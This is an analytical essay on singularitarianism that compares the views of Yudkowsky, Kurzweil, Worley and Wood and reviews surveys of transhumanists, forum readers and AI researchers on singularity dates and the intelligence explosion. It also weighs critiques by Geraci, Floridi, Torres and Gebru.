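| Person | Good by default? | Can people affect it? | Hasten it? | Suppress it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2001 | Probably ethical, perhaps not kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worley | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes, as safely as possible | Advised against it |
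| Kurzweil | Not guaranteed | How it goes, but hardly whether it comes | Yes | Thought it would fail |
| Wood | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not part of his stance | Not part of his stance |
| Yudkowsky in 2025, who had used the name earlier | No | Yes | No | Yes, by treaty |

Singularitarians came closest to a common policy in the early 2000s, when Yudkowsky, Worley and Kurzweil all thought that sooner was better and none of them wanted bans. But three well-known writers are a small sample, and two of them belonged to the same circle. Yudkowsky had also opened his mailing list for people who wanted the singularity as fast as possible, so agreement among its subscribers would be weak evidence of a wider consensus. Nor was the policy unique to singularitarians, since More, who isn't known to have used the name, also wanted speed, and many transhumanists without strong views on the singularity disliked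 bans on technology.

Whatever agreement there was didn't last. Wood's stance is compatible with wanting to slow AI down, and Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop it. Yudkowsky's own definition requires a singularitarian to work towards greater-than-human intelligence, but he allowed members to want only a particular kind of singularity. Someone who supports a ban on unsafe AI so that people can build a safe one later could therefore still claim to fit the definition.

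## What surveys show about dates and probabilities

The singularitarians quoted so far are a few prolific writers. A survey could show whether other singularitarians agreed with them by asking people whether they call themselves singularitarians and what they believe, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest evidence comes from surveys of transhumanists, readers of websites where the singularity is a common subject, and AI researchers.

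### People who supported singularitarianism

The closest survey is from 2013, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) received replies from more than 400 of its readers. About half called themselves "technoprogressive", a term for people who generally welcome human enhancement but want governments to make it safe and share out its benefits. The institute asked how far readers supported various movements, including "singularitarianism", environmentalism, trade unions and vegetarianism. A reader could support singularitarianism without being a singularitarian, just as a person can support trade unions without joining one.

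Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reported that almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. About a quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither. The survey statement that best separated supporters of singularitarianism from everyone else was the prediction that new technologies would bring sudden, "cataclysmic" social change to the whole world by 2050. Among supporters, 52% agreed, compared with 31% of the others.

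Hughes could therefore learn only a little about whether respondents agreed from knowing that they supported singularitarianism. If 48 of every 100 respondents were supporters, about 25 supporters and 16 others agreed, or 41 in all. Learning that a respondent was a supporter would raise the chance that they agreed from 41% to 52%.

The statement is a poor test of belief in a singularity, though. It doesn't mention AI or greater-than-human intelligence, so someone who expected engineered diseases to wreck civilisation could agree with it. Someone who expected a wonderful singularity in 2045 might reject it because of the word "cataclysmic", and someone who expected one in 2060 would have to reject it because of the date. The share of supporters who expected some kind of singularity may have been well above 52%.

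Part of the gap between 52% and 31% could also be a difference between transhumanists and everyone else, because more than half of the people who didn't support singularitarianism didn't support transhumanism either. Comparing supporters of singularitarianism with other transhumanists would have been more informative.

Hughes concluded that it wasn't clear what supporters meant by the singularity, or whether they thought it would be good. He wasn't neutral, since he thought quasi-religious beliefs about the singularity led people to overestimate the chance of a hard takeoff. But his doubt about what supporters meant follows from the figures.

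### What transhumanists expected

Hughes had earlier helped to look for beliefs that transhumanists share. In 2004 and 2005 the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members, and more than 1,100 replied. One aim was to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) lists the ten that drew the most agreement. They range from the statement that people have a right to use technology to extend their abilities, with which 95% agreed, to the statement that parents should be able to have children by cloning once it is safe, with which 76% agreed.

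None of the ten statements is about a singularity, an intelligence explosion or when anything will happen. The closest are that it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent (92%) and that the respondent would consider having their mind uploaded to a computer if that were the only way to continue as a conscious person (78%). These are views about what is desirable, and a person could hold both without expecting any sudden change.

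Hughes proposed that anyone who agreed with at least half of the statements was probably a transhumanist, a rule that included 96% of the respondents. This is the kind of family resemblance Bambrough described, and it can hold even if very few people accept the whole list. If the answers were independent, only about 21% of members would have agreed with all ten statements.

Almost a third of respondents to the association's third survey predicted an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", according to *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008). Reynolds, a critic of the movement, took this to mean that many transhumanists were happy to promote technologies that they expected to do great harm. Some respondents may have meant that, but others may have read "cataclysmic" as simply "enormous", and the question gave them no way to show which they meant.

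A differently worded question gave a much higher figure four years later. Hank Pellissier, IEET's managing director, surveyed 818 people in July 2012 with funding from Terasem Movement. When he asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity" (Pellissier 2012, *Transhumanists*). Another 25.8% expected slow progress, 13.3% expected people to spread through the solar system, and 3.7% expected human extinction.

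Respondents apparently had to pick one answer, although several could be true together. Someone who expected a singularity followed by the settlement of Mars had to choose between them, as did someone who expected a singularity that killed everyone. The 56.5% may therefore be lower than the share of respondents who expected a singularity. It may also be higher than the share among transhumanists in general, because of how Pellissier found his respondents. According to IEET, two supporters told their thousands of online friends and followers about the survey, and the transhumanist magazine *H+* featured it. All the respondents described themselves as transhumanists. The editor of Kurzweil's news site declined to link to the survey, partly over concerns about its methods, so it probably reached fewer of Kurzweil's readers than it might have.

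Even so, if a majority of transhumanists expected a singularity, that expectation can't do much to set singularitarians apart from other transhumanists.

Another IEET poll was easy to misread. In 2009 the institute gave its readers a list of predictions, including that a singularity was "certain" to occur before mid-century. That prediction scored 6%. In *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, Treder (2009) at first thought this meant that only about one reader in twenty agreed, and welcomed the readers' scepticism. A reader then pointed out that the software was showing each prediction's share of all the votes cast. If 100 readers had each ticked five predictions, for example, 6% of the 500 ticks would have meant that 30 readers agreed. Treder apologised and withdrew his interpretation. He also said that the institute had deliberately used words like "certain", so readers who thought a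 singularity was only likely had reason not to tick that prediction.

### The dates that forum readers gave

LessWrong has asked its readers in several surveys when they think the singularity will happen. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, ran a similar poll around the end of 2025.

| Survey | Median date for the singularity | Middle half of the answers | Median distance from the survey |
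|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2009 | 2067 | – | 58 years |
| LessWrong, 2011 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 | 69 years |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 | 17 years |
| Effective Altruism Forum, about 2025 | 2038.5 | – | About 13 years |

In about 2001, Worley wrote in his FAQ that all singularitarians predicted a singularity by about 2030. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, at least three-quarters of those who gave a date chose 2050 or later. This doesn't prove Worley wrong, because most LessWrong readers may never have called themselves singularitarians, and ten years had passed without a singularity. But his range ends at about the same date as Vinge's, so he may have been describing dates that people in his circle had read rather than forecasts they had each made.

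The answers also varied widely around the medians. In 2011 the middle half of the answers spanned a century. By 2023 it spanned 27 years, but a reader who expects a singularity in 2033 would still plan their life differently from one who expects it in 2060. Only 397 of the 558 people who took the 2023 survey gave a date. People who didn't expect a singularity had a good reason to skip the question, so the dates come disproportionately from people who expected one.

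Most of the forty-year shift in LessWrong readers' predictions between 2011 and 2023 may have come from new people. About 65% of the 2023 respondents said they had never taken an earlier survey, and half were 29 or younger. Some readers probably changed their minds after watching AI improve. Not all the 2023 respondents followed Yudkowsky closely; only 38% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, his long series of essays for the site.

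The early surveys also left it unclear what "the date of the singularity" meant for someone who wasn't sure there would be one. Suppose a respondent in 2011 thought there was a 1% chance of a singularity in each year from 2020 to 2080 and none afterwards, for a total of 60%. If the question means "when is it as likely to have happened as not?", the answer is about 2070, when the total reaches 50%. If it means "assuming it happens, what is the middle date?", the answer is about 2050, when the total reaches 30%. A respondent who gave the singularity a 45% chance of ever happening would have to answer "never" to the first question but could still give a date for the second. Later LessWrong surveys specified the second meaning.

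These results don't show what the readers meant by the singularity when they gave dates for it. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, which reports the Effective Altruism Forum results, described the singularity as "variously defined", for example as a point beyond which people can't predict or as explosive economic growth. One respondent said he would take it to mean physical resources doubling every year or faster, which he expected to happen years after AGI arrived. Another didn't see how anyone could give a median date, and put the chance of AGI by 2035 far below one in 10,000.

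The same poll gave a median of 2035 for AI that could do the intellectual work of human experts, compared with 2030 among LessWrong readers in 2023. The gap between two medians is not the same as the median gap, so the medians don't show that LessWrong readers expected a takeoff of ten years and forum users one of three and a half. The forum poll also asked when the world would "get crazy", for example through mass unemployment or political unrest. The medians put this about a year after AGI, but when the poll's author matched each person's two answers, the gap was about three years.

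The wording of LessWrong's survey question added to the problem. Some readers thought existing chatbots already did the intellectual tasks it described, so they gave a date in the past.

The forum poll's author suspected that people who worked on AI were more likely to vote and that they expected AGI sooner than other users did. Suppose, for example, that 300 of a forum's 1,000 readers expect a singularity by 2050. If 30% of those readers answer a poll but only 10% of the others do, the poll will have 90 votes for a singularity by 2050 and 70 against, so a view held by 30% of readers will appear to have 56% support. Older surveys of AI experts may have had the same problem. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* warns that several of the groups surveyed probably contained too many people who expected human-level AI soon. Goertzel helped run one such survey in 2009, which had only 21 participants,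 most of whom expected human-level AI within decades.

### How AI researchers compare

AI researchers are a useful comparison group because they know the subject and few of them are likely to call themselves singularitarians. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

The group put the case for an intelligence explosion in two steps. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Within less than five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of the 299 researchers who said how likely they thought this argument was to be broadly correct:

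| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even chance", but only about a quarter of the researchers gave it, and more of the rest put the chance below even than above. In total, 53% thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being right. AI Impacts had found similar shares in earlier years, 51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022. With 299 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so these small differences could be due to chance.

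An intelligence explosion is therefore a respectable minority view among AI researchers. Taking it seriously doesn't set singularitarians apart, though being confident of it might. Only 29% of the researchers gave the argument for it a better than 60% chance, so the two groups would differ clearly if most singularitarians did.

Other researchers in the same survey answered questions about what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of such machines, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. Different people answered the two questions, but the results suggest that researchers found very fast progress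 more likely than superintelligence. Bostrom had distinguished these two ideas in 1998, calling them Verticality and Superintelligence. Researchers also seem to have more often expected large changes to take decades than a couple of years, which is closer to Kurzweil's view than to Yudkowsky's.

On timing, the comparison is less reliable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combined the answers into a forecast that gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047. That is 17 years later than the median date LessWrong readers gave in the same year for AI that could do expert intellectual work. But the milestones are different, and the researchers' own answers depended heavily on how AI Impacts put the question:

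- Researchers who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave the chance for particular years put it 34 years away.
- Researchers who considered when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, reached a 50% chance only in 2116.

The gap between LessWrong readers' and AI researchers' answers is no larger than the gap between the researchers' own answers when the question format changed. Other outsiders gave earlier dates. Grace and colleagues report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2039 when asked in 2023, and in 2031 when asked in 2025. The Effective Altruism Forum's median of 2035 was later than the 2031 forecast, so its users' estimates weren't unusually early.

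The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked 675 of them what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster pace, 35% a slower one, and 27% the current one, so a singularitarian who wanted AI sooner would have shared that preference with many researchers.

This survey is better than the forum polls at avoiding volunteers with strong opinions. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. Only 15% of the people invited replied, but Grace and colleagues compared samples of those who did and didn't reply. Women, frequently cited authors and people who worked in industry were less likely to reply. Most such traits had no clear connection with forecasts, so Grace and colleagues found no sign of a strong bias. Only 7.6% of respondents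 had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but it also means that many answers were quick guesses about a subject that singularitarians had often studied for years.

The results also date from October 2023. The combined forecast had moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year, and AI has improved a great deal since. Comparing singularitarians with AI researchers today would require new surveys of both groups.

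### A survey that would settle the matter

A better survey would begin with lists of people who might call themselves singularitarians, such as members of transhumanist organisations, registered users of LessWrong and past visitors to the Singularity Summit. The researchers would invite a random sample from each list, pay people to reply, and describe the topic vaguely, as AI Impacts did. They would ask everyone whether they call themselves singularitarians and what they mean by it. Those who say no would be the comparison group, along with AI researchers who answer the same questions.

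The name "singularitarian" could influence respondents' answers. Yeung and Quek found that the words "liberal" and "conservative" accounted for much of the link between ideology and party, and a person who has just ticked "singularitarian" may feel they ought to expect an intelligence explosion. The question about whether respondents identify as singularitarians should therefore come at the beginning for half of them and at the end for the other half.

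The word "singularity" should appear in only one question, which asks people to choose the event they mean by it from several descriptions. After that, the questions should describe particular events:

- **Mechanism.** Respondents would judge AI Impacts' argument in its original wording, so that the answers are comparable, and then each of the five premises separately. Someone who expects AI to improve itself but doubts that one project would get far ahead could then say so.
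- **Timing.** They would first give the chance that machines will ever far exceed human intelligence. Assuming that this happens, they would then give the years by which it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. Another group would give chances for fixed years instead, to measure the effect of the format.
- **Value.** They would say whether they want such machines at all, whether they want them sooner or later than they expect them, and whether governments should be able to stop people from building them.

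A survey could also ask singularitarians to guess how others in the group would answer. AI Impacts asked a similar question when it had researchers say how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, and 44% said "not much". If singularitarians guessed that 90% of the group expected an intelligence explosion and the true figure was 50%, they would be mistaken about how widely the group shares that belief.

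The researchers would have to publish each person's full set of answers, without names. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the same people hold all the beliefs or a different majority holds each one.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough singularitarians. If 5% of the people on the lists call themselves singularitarians, the researchers would need 2,000 replies to reach 100 of them, which means sending more than 13,000 invitations at a 15% response rate. With 100 singularitarians, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. That is precise enough to distinguish them from AI researchers, 53% of whom gave the explosion argument at least an even chance, but not to show reliably whether each of four claims has more than 87.5% support, the level that guarantees a majority accepts all four.

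The survey should also include people who used the name once and have since dropped it, because without them it would leave out Yudkowsky.

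## Accounts of singularitarians as followers of one creed

Nobody has surveyed self-identified singularitarians about their beliefs, but several writers have concluded that singularitarians share a creed. Most of these writers looked for recurring beliefs in what well-known people had published. That is good evidence of what those people believe, but many of them aren't known to have called themselves singularitarians.

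### A question from another transhumanist

In September 2000, subscribers to Yudkowsky's mailing list were debating whether to call it "Singularitarians" or "Singularians". When Yudkowsky mentioned this to the Extropians, John Grigg proposed "Eliezerarians", after Yudkowsky's first name. Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap. He wrote that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. If people cared what he thought, he said, it was only because they were walking in the same direction.

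The next day Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist artist, asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to produce research about the singularity or to "exercise a belief system". She thought a belief system would take away from what could become an enormous field of study, and that people who posted to the list could simply be individuals without a group name.

Yudkowsky answered within an hour and a half: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He wrote that the purpose of debate was to choose a course of action, and that the Institute's analysis had shown building superintelligence to be significantly more promising than any other.

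His answer is only partly convincing. People can build something together for different reasons, so a joint project doesn't need a creed. But his own reason for the project was a belief that people could build a superintelligence and that doing so was better than the alternatives. Even if the Institute as a whole believed this, that is little evidence of what singularitarians who didn't work there believed.

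### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Scholars later made the comparison with religion in much more detail. Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argued that popular books about robots retell an old Jewish and Christian story, found in the Book of Revelation and in ancient works such as 4 Ezra. He matched the two versions roughly as follows:

| Ancient apocalyptic writing | Popular books about AI |
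|---|---|
| Good people suffer because of evil forces | Minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly, forget and die |
| God will soon defeat evil, as he has always planned | Evolution will soon and inevitably produce machines far more intelligent than people |
| God sets up a new kingdom | Minds move into a virtual world |
| The saved receive glorified bodies and live for ever | People upload their minds into machines and live for ever |
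| The dead rise | Computers simulate the dead so accurately that the copies count as the same people |

Geraci's main evidence was four books, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil. Moravec isn't known for calling himself a singularitarian, but Kurzweil is, and the right-hand column describes him fairly well. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest", referred to the need for a new religion, and expected the matter of the universe to turn into intelligence. Geraci also wrote that these authors consider the change morally good, citing Moravec and another AI researcher, Hugo de Garis. Kurzweil also favoured the change, but with reservations.

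Yudkowsky fits the apocalyptic account less well. In that account the outcome is fixed in advance, but he thought the singularity was not inevitable, and by 2001 he hoped for endless life without promising it.

Some of the agreement Geraci found comes from how he chose the books. He applied the name "Apocalyptic AI" to popular science that promises immortality through uploading and the resurrection of the dead, so authors who promise neither mostly fall outside it. He still included Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains instead of leaving their bodies, and David Levy, who doesn't say exactly what will happen to human minds.

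Geraci was even less strict about who counts as a believer. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, in which most contributors thought it was far off or impossible. Geraci described the essays by Robin Hanson and Vernor Vinge as the two "advancing faith in the Singularity". But ten years earlier, Hanson had spent weeks publicly questioning Vinge's version of the singularity.

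Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts and visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. In the survey, 30% had read at least one of the books. At Carnegie Mellon, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. These results show how far the ideas had spread but not how many people believed them, since people can read a book without agreeing with it. Geraci was interested in the spread because he was studying how religious ideas influence public discussion of robots. He didn't set out to describe everyone who calls themselves a singularitarian.

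Yudkowsky had complained about religious comparisons before Geraci's article appeared. In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he added a "dreaded fourth meaning", Apocalyptism, to his three schools. He imagined someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity and concludes that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge event and that "It's geek religion, man." This is a fair complaint about careless readers, but it doesn't apply to Geraci, who had read the books and cited them page by page. A better answer is that Geraci's evidence comes mostly from Moravec and Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil about a great deal.

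### What a religious ancestry would show

Even if Geraci is right about where the ideas came from, the people who hold them don't necessarily agree. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, accepts that arguments about superintelligence echo old Christian ones, but finds the same split in both. Some Christians feared the moment when mind or spirit would become perfect, because it might be the end of everything human. Gregory of Nyssa, in the fourth century, warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. Others, such as the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, wanted to become godlike at once and threw off moral rules to do it. Moynihan compares the cautious Christians with people who work on AI safety, and the impatient ones with today's accelerationists. If he is right, singularitarians could have inherited this disagreement rather than a shared set of beliefs.

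Moynihan also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, so that good wins and history proves to have had a purpose. After an extinction, the universe continues with nobody left to care about it. Yudkowsky has expected something close to each at different times. His "Shiva-Singularity" of 2000, in which people die while creating something better, resembles an apocalypse. In the disaster that he and Soares predicted in 2025, people die without creating anything better. Calling both apocalyptic obscures one of the largest changes in his views.

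Religious origins don't settle whether the beliefs are true, either. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is a secular form of Christian expectation, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which people then stretched to answer questions that Christianity had taught them to ask. Moynihan sides with Blumenberg. He thinks that people who worry about AI should watch for this kind of stretching, but that the risks may still be real.

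### Floridi's three dogmas

The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives a shorter creed. Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L*, published in 2015, attributes three "dogmas" to singularitarians:

1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future.
2. There is a major risk that it will dominate humanity.
3. People alive now have a primary responsibility to make sure that it either never happens or turns out to be benign.

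Floridi didn't derive these beliefs from people who call themselves singularitarians. He assigned everyone who believes in "true AI" to a "Church of Singularitarians", and named Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as people who had joined. His evidence for Musk was a tweet that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The blog post *Future of AI 5* (2016) shows how easily an outsider can group people this way. The whole post is about "the Singularians", and its writer found out only afterwards that the movement already had names, including "Singularitarianism".

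Even so, the dogmas can be compared with what people who did use the name have written:

| Person | Likely before long | Might dominate people | Prevent it or make it benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in the late 1990s | Yes | No, it would be moral | No special effort needed |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Expects people to merge with it | Steer it, since nobody can stop it |
| Wood | Possible within decades | Yes, as one of several outcomes | Steer it |
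| Yudkowsky in 2025 | Yes, unless governments act | It would kill everyone | Prevent it |

Floridi described the creed's followers as people who worry about AI, but most of the early singularitarians were enthusiasts. Yudkowsky fitted this description worst in 1999, when he opened a mailing list for singularitarians, and best in 2025, when he wanted nobody to build a superintelligence.

People can also satisfy the third dogma while pursuing opposing goals. One person might try to build a kind superintelligence and another might try to stop anyone from building one, though both agree that the outcome matters.

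Floridi (2022) restated the dogmas in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* and weakened the first to "likely or at least not impossible". It is harder to find anyone who rejects this version, singularitarian or not, and many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 would presumably have accepted it. Floridi also made belief in Good's intelligence explosion part of belonging to the Church, though that belief isn't one of the dogmas and Wood's stance doesn't include it.

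Floridi calls singularitarianism irrefutable, like all views based on faith. He is right that a vague prediction with no date can't be proved wrong, but Vinge and Kurzweil both gave dates, so theirs can be. Yudkowsky also did not hold his views as dogma, in the sense of refusing to give them up.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat singularitarianism as one part of what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, the subject of a manifesto by Ben Goertzel, is a programme for merging with technology and spreading through the universe. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future.

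Gebru and Torres set out the argument in a 2024 paper. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they used writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven ideologies have four things in common:

- **Origins and members.** All seven are connected to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists helped to develop, and many people belong to more than one.
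- **Expectations about the end.** They promise a utopia and warn of an apocalypse.
- **Prejudice.** Gebru and Torres find discriminatory attitudes throughout the community, including a preoccupation with IQ.
- **Influence.** Billionaires have given them enormous sums.

Only the expectations about the end are beliefs about AI. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres described the singularitarian version as the expectation that the singularity will play an essential part in bringing about a technological utopia with abundance for everyone. Torres wrote only that an intelligence explosion would "perhaps" drive it. Kurzweil, whom Torres quotes, comes close to this expectation. Wood's stance doesn't match, because it requires only that very good and very bad outcomes are both possible. The definitions of Mark Plus and Yudkowsky don't require anyone to expect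 a utopia either.

In one article, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" both as a person who endorses most or all of the bundle and as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The first definition requires accepting at least four of the seven ideologies, but someone could meet the second without believing any of them, for instance by working for one organisation and taking money from another. Torres gives as examples Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the philosopher William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange. Of these six, only Yudkowsky is known for having called himself a singularitarian. Marc Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but he was adopting a name that critics had invented.

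Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have grown into one another until nobody can see the borders. This comparison supports the claim that neighbouring movements overlap, but the seven as a whole could still have very little in common. If half the members of each movement also belonged to the next one on the list, regardless of which others they had joined, only one in 64 members of the first movement would belong to all seven. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) more cautiously describes TESCREAL as a name for "distinct but overlapping communities".

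Other critics reject the grouping itself. *Against TESCREALISM* argues that anyone can discredit a view by grouping it with bad things, just as they could attack an atheist by listing the crimes of godless governments. This objection is too hasty, because Gebru and Torres didn't pick the seven movements at random. The same people moved between several of them, as Yudkowsky did when he went from the Extropian list to founding LessWrong. James Hughes, who had surveyed transhumanists for years, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, likened the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory, and discussed the subject again in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

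Ozy Brennan objects in Asterisk that Torres treats anyone who believes one of the ideas as believing all of them, though many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres could reply that they never claimed everyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. They acknowledge that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to these views. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, explains that their main question is what motivates the drive to build it. A few rich and influential believers could be enough to start a race, whatever the other members think.

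### Can people share a story and still disagree?

In the Truthdig article, Torres argues that singularitarians share the same grand story even when they quarrel. In this account, people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want it as fast as possible both see advanced technology as the way to a world of almost unimaginable flourishing, and they disagree only about whether this particular technology will get us there. The Social Science Research Council has published a similar description, in which optimists and "doomers" both expect the singularity but disagree about how it ends.

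There is some truth in this. Yudkowsky still believed part of the story after he turned against building AI. When someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough people should survive to rebuild, because there would then still be a chance of "reaching the stars someday".

Brennan also accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions, and lists them more precisely than Torres does:

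- Human minds aren't special or unique.
- The future is going to become very strange very quickly.
- AI is one of the most important technologies for deciding what happens.
- Intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

Brennan compares this to American politics. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on little, but a medieval peasant would notice that both think citizens should choose their leaders and that the same laws should apply to everyone.

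Yudkowsky and Kurzweil would probably accept all four assumptions. Wood's stance supports the second and third but doesn't cover the assumption about the stars. No well-known self-identified singularitarian clearly rejects the list. The best-known singularitarians may well have had a common story, even though they disagreed about dates.

But the story isn't distinctive to singularitarians. By Brennan's account, Andreessen accepts it, though he isn't known for calling himself a singularitarian. Max More, who doubted the intelligence explosion, would probably accept most of it too. Likewise, the peasant learns nothing new about whether someone believes in elections from hearing that they are a Democrat, if nearly all Republicans believe in elections too.

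Believing the story also doesn't determine what a person will want done. Yudkowsky is the clearest case, because he kept his hopes for the far future but went from trying to build superintelligence to campaigning against it. A shared doctrine would have to include the claims he changed his mind about.

A story that fits both sides of every dispute is also hard to test. Critics who say that singularitarians share such a story should be able to describe a singularitarian who doesn't share it. Yudkowsky's Principles allowed for one, a member who expects only rapid economic growth, but nobody seems to have looked for real examples.

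### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a shared outlook more exactly. They divide writers on AI into "transformationalists", who largely take for granted that AGI is coming and will transform society, and sceptics, who doubt it. Transformationalists openly disagree about when and how AGI will arrive and whether it will be beneficial. According to Fisher and Severini, they still share a view of history in which technology drives change and progress follows long-term patterns that have a direction. Fisher and Severini trace this view to the singularitarians.

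In their account, each writer has to answer three questions, at least implicitly. The first is whether something that isn't biological can be intelligent, and whether we could tell. The second is how much of the past we should study before making a prediction. The third is whether new ideas will overcome obstacles faster than obstacles appear, more slowly, or at about the same rate, since runaway progress happens only in the first case.

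Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Wood, who have all called themselves singularitarians, agree on the first question that machines could be intelligent. They disagree on the second. Kurzweil begins his trend with the formation of chemical structures after the Big Bang. Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion rests on a mind's ability to redesign itself, and would work just as well if technology had stood still for the previous thousand years. On the third question, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect ideas to prevail, but Kurzweil bases this on a universal law and Yudkowsky on a feedback loop that hasn't started yet.

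Fisher and Severini's own evidence suggests that some of the sceptics also hold the shared view of history. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, has argued for years that growth follows S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve but thinks a new one always takes over, and says that he and Modis differ only about how long the levelling off will take. Both assume that one kind of curve can describe a huge variety of events. Modis once used an S-curve to estimate that internet use would stop growing at about 72%, though he meant this as an illustration. In the United States, it has reached about 92%.

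People can also hold this outlook without calling themselves singularitarians. Fisher and Severini suggest that it shaped even the expert surveys that Bostrom used in 2014 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. This is a plausible guess, but they have no measure of what those respondents had read or believed.

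They also distinguish "strong" transformationalists, who think the change is inevitable, from "weak" ones, who think it only likely. They count Kurzweil as strong, along with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who has tried to keep his distance from singularitarianism. Yudkowsky, who did call himself a singularitarian, is closer to the weak ones because he thought the singularity depended on what people did. Holding the strong view and identifying as a singularitarian therefore don't always go together.

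## How membership and beliefs become connected

Suppose a good survey found that 80% of self-identified singularitarians expected an intelligence explosion, compared with 50% of similar people who didn't use the name. We would know that the name and the belief were correlated, but not why. People might have come to expect an explosion after they started calling themselves singularitarians, or they might have adopted the name because they already expected one.

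### Five ways to get the same figure

A name and a view can become connected in at least five ways:

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The name applies only to people who hold the view | The agreement disappears under a looser definition |
| Selection | People who already hold the view join | New members held it before they joined |
| Influence | Members persuade one another | The same people hold it more often after joining than before |
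| Exit | Members who reject the view leave or drop the name | Former members reject it more often than those who stay |
| Common cause | Members and outsiders get the view from the same books or events | Outsiders who read the same books hold it just as often |

Every singularitarian in Yudkowsky's activist sense wants a singularity by definition, so a survey showing that they want one would add no new information. According to LessWrong, people first used the word particularly for the movement around the Singularity Institute. Someone who surveyed that movement in 2000 and Kurzweil's readers in 2006 might have seen support for activism fall sharply, even if nobody had changed their mind.

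Kurzweil is a clear case of selection. He had been publishing his views on accelerating technology for years before he called a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Most members leave no such record, so researchers would have to ask newcomers what they believe as they join. Long-standing members' recollections are less reliable, because people often misremember their old opinions as closer to their present ones.

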